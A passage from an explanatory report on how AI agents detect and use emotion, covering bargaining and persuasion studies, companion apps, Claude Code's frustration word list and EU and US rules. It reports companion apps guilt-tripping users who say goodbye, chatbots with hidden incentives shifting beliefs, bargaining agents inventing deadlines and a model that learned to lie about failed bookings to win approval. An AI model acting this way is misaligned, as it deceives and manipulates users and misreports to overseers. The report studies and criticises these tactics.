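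In EvoEmo, by contrast, buyers with a fixed negative emotion often got better prices than buyers with no emotional instructions. The two results are compatible. Negative emotions made negotiations more likely to break down in EvoEmo too, but both sides had instructions to be flexible and reach an agreement, whereas many of the buyers in *Deal Me Maybe* had no acceptable deal to find. Luca and colleagues had also told each agent how its emotion should affect its bargaining, for example, to be firm when angry. When they repeated the experiment with only the emotion label, the pattern was almost the same, so those directions do not explain it.

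The size of the effects varied between models, but in all five, angry buyers almost never agreed and happy buyers agreed most often. Overall deal rates ranged from 8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In EvoEmo, the most effective emotion also depended on the seller's model. GPT-5-mini sellers conceded to anger and disgust, DeepSeek sellers to sadness and fear, and Gemini sellers to hardly any fixed emotion. A tactic that works on one language model may therefore fail on another. It may also fail on people, and none of these four bargaining studies had a human negotiator.

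### Anger in disputes between people

Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, cite earlier research in which anger encouraged compromise when people were negotiating a new deal but provoked retaliation in a dispute. People who can't agree on a new deal can usually go elsewhere, but in a dispute something has already gone wrong between them. An example would be Maria turning up for an evening appointment and finding the clinic closed.

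The researchers analysed 2,025 typed disputes between pairs of people. One person played a buyer who had ordered a basketball shirt for a sick nephew and received the wrong one, and the other played a seller who insisted that the advertisement had been accurate. GPT-4o labelled the emotions afterwards, but no AI took part in the conversations.

Pairs failed to settle 19% of the disputes, compared with 3% in a similar collection of ordinary negotiations. The failure rate was 33% in the quarter of conversations with the most reported frustration and 6% in those with the least.

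GPT-4o's anger scores correlated at 0.54 with this reported frustration (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.29 for an older emotion classifier. GPT-4o's result looks better than most earlier comparisons with people's own reports, but the task was also easier. Participants reported how much frustration each side had expressed, rather than how much they had felt. The researchers also averaged both people's answers and compared them with GPT-4o's average over the whole conversation, whereas an agent deciding what to say next needs an estimate for a single message.

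Buyers started out angrier than sellers whether or not the pair eventually settled. When they failed to settle, sellers had answered anger with anger, and both sides grew angrier. When the pair did settle, sellers had stayed calmer and shown more compassion from the start, and the buyers' anger faded. This does not prove that staying calm settles disputes, because nobody assigned sellers to be calm. A seller who intended from the beginning to give a refund would have had less reason to get angry.

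The emotion labels alone explained almost half of the variation in how buyers felt about the process and about the seller. In an earlier study of ordinary negotiations, anger explained only about 5% of the variation in satisfaction. Recognising emotion may therefore be most informative when someone already has a grievance. A mediator could use it to step in before a quarrel gets worse, though Rakshit and colleagues warn that others could use the same findings to escalate conflicts on purpose.

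### Persuasion with and without a model of the person's mind

A persuader may succeed by working out what a particular person knows and wants, or by using arguments that work on most people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) presents a game designed to tell these apart. "Theory of mind" is the ability to understand what people do in terms of their beliefs and desires.

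In the game, a persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, A, B and C. The persuader knows the effects of all three and wants the target to choose A. The target is missing four facts and at first prefers C. If it learns all four, it will prefer B. To get the target to choose A, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and withhold the other two.

In half of the games, the researchers showed the persuader what the target knew and valued. In the other half they hid this, so the persuader had to ask or guess. The persuader was either a person or o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. In the first experiment, the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts. In later experiments, the targets were people, who either played a role with assigned values or acted on their own values.

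| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 succeeded | Human persuaders succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

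When o3 had to find out for itself what the target knew and valued, it did no better than chance against the rational program. It persuaded people at least as well as humans did, but its lead was statistically significant only when it could see this information.

When o3 was not told what people knew or wanted, it asked them only about once every two games, while human persuaders asked more than once per game. It also gave people two to three times as many facts as human persuaders did. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without planning around what the other person knows or wants, for example through rhetoric or the volume of information.

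People may also have made the job easier by volunteering what they cared about, which the program never did. o3 might also do badly with the program for other reasons, such as trouble planning several steps ahead. The experiments with people were small, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. The researchers kept 184 of 413 games in one experiment and 146 of 422 in the other. They dropped the rest mostly because targets had started with a choice that didn't match their values.

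The persuaders' success was not always good for the targets. In the role-playing experiment, human persuaders received a dollar for each success, and targets received a dollar for each choice that best served their assigned values. Bonuses averaged 55 cents for persuaders and 9 cents for targets.

### Hidden incentives and changed beliefs

The targets in that game knew that somebody was trying to persuade them. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, by Shen and colleagues, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as money, health, privacy, careers and relationships, without knowing that it might have a hidden aim. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, such as selling a product or making the user more dependent, some had a beneficial one, and others had none. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot used a profile of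 the person's background, values and personality.

Before and after the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed with a related statement, from 0 to 100. For example, a person who asked whether to start investing rated the claim that investing more is generally beneficial, even when the risk is high. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief.

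Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, up or down. That average includes conversations with harmless chatbots, so it does not measure the effect of manipulation. A smaller experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people produced almost the same average. The participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so the changes may not have lasted.

Shen and colleagues then checked whether existing methods for detecting manipulation could identify the conversations that changed people's beliefs most. Eight of the nine scores they tried had no clear relationship with the size of the change. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. A detector may correctly flag manipulative wording that changes nobody's mind and miss a suggestion that has a large effect without using any obvious tactic. A company that checks its chatbot only for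 manipulative phrases could therefore miss much of the harm.

Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's new rating from the conversation and the original rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's profile did not reliably help. It raised DeepSeek-V3.1's correlation from 0.38 to 0.42, but GPT-4o's barely changed, from about 0.46 to 0.45.

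### Does reading emotion make a persuader stronger?

None of these experiments varied only whether the persuader could read emotion, so they don't directly test the effect of that ability. Moore and colleagues used a game about knowledge and values. Shen and colleagues used profiles of lasting traits, whereas frustration can appear within two messages.

Some evidence suggests the effect may be small. In the game, o3 persuaded people about half the time while asking almost nothing about them. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which a chatbot with only a hidden objective influenced decisions almost as much as one that also used explicit psychological strategies. If general arguments account for most of the persuasion, an estimate of the person's mood may add little.

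But o3 did well when the researchers gave it a description of the target's mind, much as an emotion detector would give information to an agent. When people acted on their own values, the description raised o3's success from 43% to 94%, although the difference was no longer significant when the researchers excluded fewer games. When people played assigned roles, the smaller rise from 51% to 66% could be due to chance. Even if the description did help, the benefit may not carry over to emotion, because a person's annoyance may only suggest when to stop talking, while their concern for privacy suggests which argument to use.

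A direct test of whether emotion reading adds persuasive power would give the same persuader an accurate estimate of each person's emotion in half of the conversations and an estimate of someone else's emotion in the other half. If emotion reading helps, the persuader should change more beliefs with the accurate estimates. The test should also record whether people moved towards well-supported beliefs, because a persuader could use the estimate to explain something more patiently or to press a point when the person is vulnerable.

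### Keeping people talking after goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika, Chai and Character.ai offer users an artificial friend or partner. Researchers examined how the most popular of these apps responded to 1,200 real farewells from users. In 37% of cases, the app used one of six emotional tactics to delay the user's departure, such as making them feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. The figure was 43% in an earlier version of the paper.

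The researchers then recreated these tactics in controlled chats, in experiments with 3,300 adults chosen to represent the US population. Some manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, but from a low baseline, because people who have said goodbye normally do little more. If they usually sent one further message per ten farewells, a fourteenfold increase would mean 14. For an app with millions of users, that could still add up to a lot of extra time.

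The researchers' analysis pointed to curiosity and anger at being pressured, not enjoyment, as the reasons people stayed. Someone may stay to find out what the app was hinting at, or to object to how it is treating them. A company that counts only messages or minutes would record both as success.

These results also make the earlier example of an assistant that gains from a pointless delay less hypothetical, because people stayed after a message that made them angry. The results do not show whether any app learned to send such messages by maximising engagement or a developer programmed it to.

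The apps reacted to the user's goodbye, so they did not need to detect an emotion to time their tactics. People usually announce that they are leaving, and even a short list of phrases would probably catch many farewells, although keyword lists are poor at finding frustration. Banning emotion detectors would therefore not stop this manipulation. A detector might still help an app choose which tactic to use on each person, but these experiments did not test that.

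A goodbye is also about the clearest sign of impatience a person can give. If Tom writes that he has to go because his train has arrived, the assistant doesn't need to estimate his mood. It should save his details and let him leave. An agent that answers with a reason to stay has correctly recognised that he wants to leave and is using that to try to keep him talking against his wishes.

These tactics can hurt the company too. In the final experiment, they made people more likely to see the app as manipulative, to intend to stop using it and to speak badly of it. People also thought the company was more exposed to legal action. Coercive or needy messages did the most damage. Companies therefore have reason to avoid the crudest tactics, but less reason to give up a subtler one that makes people curious, because people may not recognise it as manipulation.

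## Deployed products and the rules that apply to them

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published source code for its coding assistant, Claude Code. Developers who read it found a list of swear words and phrases expressing annoyance that the program looks for in users' messages. Companies rarely disclose how they track frustration, so this is the clearest public example of a detector in a widely used product.

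### The word list in Claude Code

According to *Inside Claude Code*, Anthropic had left a source map in version 2.1.88. This file turns scrambled code back into its readable form. Alex Kim (2026), an independent developer, wrote one of the first detailed analyses, *The Claude Code Source Leak*.

The list is a regular expression, which is a formula for describing patterns of text. If any part of a message matches, the program records "is_negative: true" in its usage statistics. A reader's comment on Slashdot (2026) reproduces the pattern. It contains abbreviations such as "wtf" and "ffs", a number of insults and swear phrases, and milder expressions such as "this sucks", "so frustrating" and "awful". The matching is literal, which has odd results:

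| Message | Flagged? |
|---|---|
| "This is so frustrating" | Yes |
| "This is very frustrating" | No |
| "Please rename this awful variable" | Yes |
| "wtf, that actually worked!" | Yes |
| "That's the third time you've deleted my tests" | No |

None of Maria's messages to the dental clinic would match either. The keyword list in the booking system described earlier had the same weakness and found only 1% of frustrated conversations. Anthropic's list might find more if programmers swear at their tools more than patients swear at a clinic, but nobody has published its recall.

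Kim told Scientific American, in *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, that a regular expression costs almost nothing to run, while having a language model check every message would be expensive at Claude Code's scale. He also said that the flag doesn't change the model's replies and is "just a product health metric" that shows whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Ludditus' *Dafuq* (2026) quotes another developer who read the code the same way. Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment.

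A detector that misses most frustrated messages can still be useful for this purpose. In an invented example, users send a million messages, 5% of them frustrated, and the list flags 10% of the frustrated messages and 0.2% of the others, which makes 6,900 flags. If a bad release raises the share of frustrated messages to 6%, the number of flags rises to 7,880. The count understates the change, since frustration rose by 20% and flags by only 14%. The count could also rise without any increase in frustration if a release attracted more people who swear out of habit.

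The same list would be a poor trigger for changing an agent's plan, since it would miss 45,000 of the 50,000 frustrated messages.

Kim's account is limited because the leaked code is for the program that runs on the user's computer. It can show that the program records a flag, but not everything that Anthropic does with the flag afterwards. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Scientific American that how a company uses such information is "a separate governance question" from how simple the detector is. A company may collect a signal for one purpose and later use it for another that users did not expect or agree to. Bogen compares this with older internet platforms, which came to use small traces of behaviour to decide what people saw and how to categorise them.

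A company could also use the flag to enforce rules against abuse, since a record of who swears would be an obvious starting point. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*, Anthropic has prohibited "sustained and needless" abuse of Claude since 12 November 2026, and it can warn, restrict or suspend people who break its usage policy. There is no public evidence that Anthropic uses the word list this way, and it told TechRadar (*Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?*) that the rule doesn't apply to common frustration. But a company that wanted to do this would only need to connect two systems it already had, and users wouldn't notice the change.

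### Labelling what went wrong

Some companies sell software that labels friction in other companies' conversations. One of them, Agnost AI, also examined the leaked code. Agnost AI's *We Dug Into Claude Code's Source Code* describes several features besides the word list:

- A second list contains corrections such as "that's not right" and "you misunderstood". A match brings up a banner that offers to report a problem.
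- A survey appears in 0.5% of sessions and asks whether the session was bad, fine or good. After a "bad" rating, the program can send the transcript to Anthropic for review.
- A command has a language model read a whole session and label it frustrated, dissatisfied, likely satisfied, satisfied or happy.
- If the session went badly, the model also picks a cause, such as a misunderstood request, buggy code or excessive changes.

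Agnost AI has a commercial reason to make this kind of monitoring look sophisticated and necessary, and some of its claims are doubtful. It states that a message with "why did you do that" always comes from a frustrated user, but a programmer may just want to know the reason. It also says that regular expressions capture 80% of the signal, but gives no data. It lists "useless" and "terrible" as words that trigger the negative flag, but in the pattern on Slashdot they count only after a swear word.

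The list of causes is probably more useful than the mood labels, because a developer who sees a rising share of "excessive changes" has some idea what to fix, whereas a rising share of "frustrated" sessions shows only that something is wrong. The mood scale also treats frustration as a stronger form of dissatisfaction and has no label for impatience, so a session with somebody like Tom, who got correct answers too slowly, has no obvious place on it.

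Agnost AI also describes two features that do affect what Claude Code does next. When a user rejects an action, the program adds a note to the model that the next message may contain a correction worth remembering. Every five turns, a separate model looks for explicit corrections and proposes lasting changes to the assistant's behaviour. If this description is right, Claude Code adapts to what people reject and correct, but only counts how often they swear. This division is sensible because corrections contain the information needed for a repair, which insults usually lack.

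In customer service, a company can use similar labels to decide when a human should take over. But transferring customers only after they show signs of anger is too late for those who wanted a human from the start. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports a 2025 Tidio survey in which about 30% of respondents would rather wait for a human even when a chatbot was ready to answer, and 11% would pay extra to talk to one. A visible "talk to a person" button would let these customers reach a human without the company having to detect their anger.

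Ending the conversation is a much harsher response. Anthropic gave Claude this ability in August 2025, as part of its research into whether AI systems have welfare that matters morally. It is the company's main way of enforcing the new rule on abuse. Tom's Guide reports that people can usually start a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and try again. Even a short interruption could cause problems for a patient who needs an appointment, so distinguishing abuse from frustration matters more in a clinic's system than in a general chatbot.

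### How many people swear at chatbots

The best recent figure is that a third of chatbot users in an American sample had sent at least one swear word, insult or slur. Tom's Guide reports that it comes from Searchable, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers. Searchable analysed more than 8 million messages that volunteers sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. Other surveys give very different results, including one by the German industry association Bitkom, which heise online covers in *Men insult AI bots*.

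| Survey | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Searchable | Messages from an opt-in panel | 33% swore at or insulted a chatbot at least once in a year |
| Tidio | People's own answers | Nearly 70% admitted swearing at a chatbot out of frustration |
| Bitkom | 1,005 people's own answers | 6% had insulted an AI bot |

The surveys asked different questions of different people. Somebody who types "damn it" has sworn but may not feel they insulted anyone. Tidio's respondents could count any chatbot they had ever used, while Searchable examined three general assistants over one year. People may also forget what they typed or decline to mention it, and examining their messages avoids this problem. But people who agree to share their chats may not be typical, and may behave better because they know somebody is reading.

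None of these figures measures how common frustration is. Searchable's 33% includes anyone who had one outburst in a year but leaves out people who get stuck every day and stay polite. People who swear can also be satisfied. In Tidio's survey, 75% of respondents were satisfied with their most recent chatbot conversation.

Searchable also found that 19% of derogatory messages came after the chatbot failed to follow instructions, 18% after it gave a wrong answer and 15% after it misunderstood a request. Other triggers included slow replies and overlong answers, which relate more to impatience than to frustration.

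The chatbot's next reply solved the problem for 24% of complaints that contained swearing or insults, compared with 35% of complaints in plain language. By the end of the conversation, according to Tom's Guide, 35% of the complaints with swearing or insults were still unresolved, compared with 24% of the plain ones. An AI model judged whether each problem was solved. Swearing may have made the replies worse, perhaps because an insult takes the place of a useful correction. Or people may swear more when a problem is already hard to solve, in which case politeness would not have helped. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to send the same complaint with and without the insult.

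Conversations in which a user swears while complaining seem less likely to end well. This gives some support to using a word list to measure how well a product is working, though such a list would miss people who leave or who complain without swearing.

### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data is data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, walk or typing rhythm. The Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply the ban only to systems that use biometric data, so it does not cover inferring an emotion from the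 words of a written text.

| What the system analyses | Treatment under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| The words a customer types | Not emotion recognition |
| A customer's voice or typing rhythm | Allowed, but high-risk |
| A call-centre employee's voice | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| A student's voice, in an app their school requires | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| The same student's voice, in an app they chose themselves | Allowed, but high-risk |
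| The words an employee types into a work program | Outside the ban |

The Commission discusses call centres that track customers' anger or impatience from their voices, for example to help employees cope with angry callers. The workplace ban does not cover these systems because they are aimed at customers. But they are high-risk, which brings duties such as managing risks and keeping records, and the company has to tell callers about them. The bank's voice assistant in the earlier experiment would probably be high-risk too. If a clinic's assistant inferred the same impatience from Tom's typed replies, those duties would not apply.

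This also puts Claude Code's word list outside the ban, even though many people use the program at work. A hand-written list probably isn't an AI system under the Act anyway. It is less clear whether a coding assistant that detected irritation in a programmer's voice would fall outside the ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that it is unclear whether the ban covers products that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcription tool.

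The Act is also unclear about intentions. Its definition of emotion recognition includes them, but the workplace ban mentions only emotions. A system that predicts from a caller's voice that they are about to hang up might be inferring an intention, an emotion or both. The Commission wants the ban read broadly and warns companies not to avoid it by calling an emotion an "attitude".

One reason given in the Act for the strict treatment is doubt about accuracy, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The same doubt applies to text, since annotators and writers agreed only weakly in Labat and colleagues' study of customer-service chats. For the clinic, whether the strict treatment applies therefore depends on the kind of data the assistant uses, and depends little on how reliable the result is or what the assistant does with it.

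Data-protection law applies to all of these systems, including those that read text. Future of Privacy Forum describes the Budapest Bank case of 2022, in which Hungary's data-protection authority found that the bank had broken several privacy principles by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of employees and customers. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It treated the recordings as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data, so a company whose detector falls outside the AI Act's definition may still have to justify using it.

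### The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities

Two other bans in the AI Act apply to text as well as voice. The first covers manipulation, and the European Commission lists four conditions that must all hold:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
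4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A system can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intended the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn better feedback in training. This happened in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, where a model rewarded for approval learned to lie about failed bookings. A company could not defend such a model just by showing that nobody had told it to lie. However, the Commission would not count manipulation as purposeful if it is incidental and the company has taken suitable precautions.

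The Act's ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot control or resist, so a chatbot's open guilt trip could qualify. This fits Robert Noggle's position in the philosophers' dispute described at the beginning, whereas Susser and colleagues would not call an open guilt trip manipulation.

The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include altering people's sense of time in a way that causes "impatience and dependence". The sales assistant described earlier, which added a pointless "checking availability" delay to wear people down, might fit this example. It would break the ban only if it also met the other conditions, including significant harm, which most train seat upgrades would not cause.

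The second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It too requires a distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Momentary frustration and being in a hurry are not on this list. An assistant that presses a sale on Maria because she is worn out is not exploiting her age, a disability or poverty. The case would be harder if the tactic worked because someone's ADHD made waiting unusually difficult, since that vulnerability would arise from a disability.

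Frustration fits better under the first ban. The Commission says manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors" that make people easier to influence, and being tired of a conversation is one such factor. Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average person, but they can examine its effect on a particular individual when the manipulation is personalised, such as when an assistant times an offer to someone's mood.

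Harm is the hardest condition to meet. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is serious enough depends on how severe and lasting the effects are, how many people they reach and how vulnerable those people are. Short-lived, reversible effects usually count for less unless they happen often. A single guilt-inducing reply to a goodbye would therefore probably not breach this ban. The Commission says the ban does cover a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like use, which could lead to harms such as suicidal behaviour.

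Ordinary persuasion remains legal. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the Commission considers personalised advertising "not inherently manipulative", as long as it avoids the forbidden techniques and does not exploit vulnerabilities. A shop may therefore use what it knows about a customer to choose an offer, but it takes a bigger risk if it uses a sign of exhaustion to time the offer for when the customer is least likely to read the terms.

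### Enforcement

These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone who believes a company has broken a ban.

The Commission published its guidelines two days after the bans took effect, so its examples are interpretations, not decided cases. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission recommends reading the bans narrowly because the fines are high, which makes it harder to prove a breach in borderline cases.

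The Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply to emotion recognition by voice from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

Authorities will find mood-based manipulation hard to prove, because a customer sees one offer and cannot know that a calmer customer would not have received it. An investigator would need either the company's records of what the system estimated and which offers followed, or test customers who varied only in mood. The simulated customers used to test agents could fill that role cheaply.

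### US state laws on companion chatbots

The United States has no general equivalent of these bans, but states have been passing chatbot laws. JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counted about 100 state chatbot bills this year, 16 of which had become law by August (*AI Chatbots*, 2026).

In two earlier laws, states focused on suicide risk and reminders to users. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies that offer AI companions to have a way to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's, in force since January 2026, has similar rules about suicide and requires companies to suggest a break at least every three hours to users they know are minors.

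These laws require a chatbot to pay attention to one kind of distress but don't regulate how it responds to milder feelings such as frustration. The reminders depend on the time, so they don't require the chatbot to detect the user's mood. They might help somebody who has lost track of time, but they wouldn't stop an app from trying to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye, as companion apps did in more than a third of the farewells described earlier.

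Neither law covers a bot that a company uses only for customer service. Maria and Tom would have to rely on general consumer law, which forbids deceptive practices whether or not a chatbot is involved.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers also write their own rules. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under the constitution, Claude should not influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning, and it may appeal to their emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a practical test, the constitution adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

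These rules allow an assistant to tell a worried patient that a swollen jaw needs attention today, because the worry fits the facts, but not to use that worry to sell teeth whitening. This is close to Noggle's early account, in which manipulation moves an emotion away from what the situation warrants. The disclosure test also partly reflects Susser and colleagues' concern with hidden influence.

The constitution also says Claude should notice how people are doing. In one example, a user says their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, and Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. The constitution leaves this to Claude's judgement, which seems right, since a person with an hour to save their job may want only working code. It also says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds something to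 their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does but may not turn it against its users. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to use tactics such as false urgency, threats or emotional exploitation against users' interests, whatever the business has instructed.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. The assistant also may not adopt selling more of OpenAI's services as a goal in itself. These rules are a better fit for a goal the model picked up in training than for a sales target a shop wrote into its instructions. Other OpenAI rules do apply to the shop's case, including those on honesty towards users. The Model Spec also warns against flattery and against encouraging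 people to rely on the assistant emotionally at the expense of their real relationships.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but they are not evidence that the models behave that way. The bargaining programs described earlier, some of which ran on OpenAI's models, claimed poverty and invented deadlines without anyone asking them to lie. Because the rules are published, outsiders can at least test whether a model follows them when a customer is tired and the model's instructions reward a sale.

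### A hurried customer and a costly default

Suppose the dental clinic is in the EU and sells a care plan for €15 a month, with a one-year minimum term. The assistant normally asks patients whether they want it. When it infers from short replies that somebody is in a hurry, it adds the plan to the booking without asking and shows the price below the appointment details. Tom, whose train is arriving, presses "Confirm" and owes €180 for the year.

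The rules on emotion recognition do not apply, because the assistant used only Tom's words. If he had phoned and the assistant had judged his hurry from his voice, it would count as high-risk, but the default would be no more or less harmful. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't protect him either, because having to catch a train does not count as a disability or an economic situation.

The manipulation ban comes closer to applying. The assistant picks the patients least likely to read the terms, and some of them agree to something they would otherwise have refused. But €180 may not amount to significant harm, even if the clinic does this to thousands of people, because the Commission expects the effect on each individual to be significant. A €6,000 loan for implants would be a stronger case. The Independent reports that the prohibited practices include AI-driven designs that manipulate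 people into "substantial financial commitments".

Older consumer law gives Tom a simpler remedy. Under the EU's 2011 Consumer Rights Directive, a business needs a customer's express consent to any payment on top of the main price. If it relies on a default that the customer has to reject, the customer can get the money back. Tom does not have to prove that the assistant detected his mood or manipulated him, or that he suffered serious harm.

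The developers' rules are stricter than the AI Act here because they have no threshold for harm. If the clinic built its assistant on Claude, the assistant would fail the disclosure test, because no honest assistant could comfortably write, "I added the plan because you seemed too rushed to check." Under the Model Spec, placing the price where a hurried person will miss it comes close to concealing a relevant fact, although the clinic rather than the model chose the goal.

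A default can also help someone in a hurry. If the assistant skips a question and sends Tom the standard text-message reminder, he saves a turn and loses nothing. The care plan is different because a wrong guess costs him €180 and the clinic gains from his mistake. The assistant could ask a plain yes-or-no question that includes the price, but that would add a turn when Tom is in a hurry. It would be better to leave the plan out of the booking and put the offer in the confirmation email, which he can read on the train.
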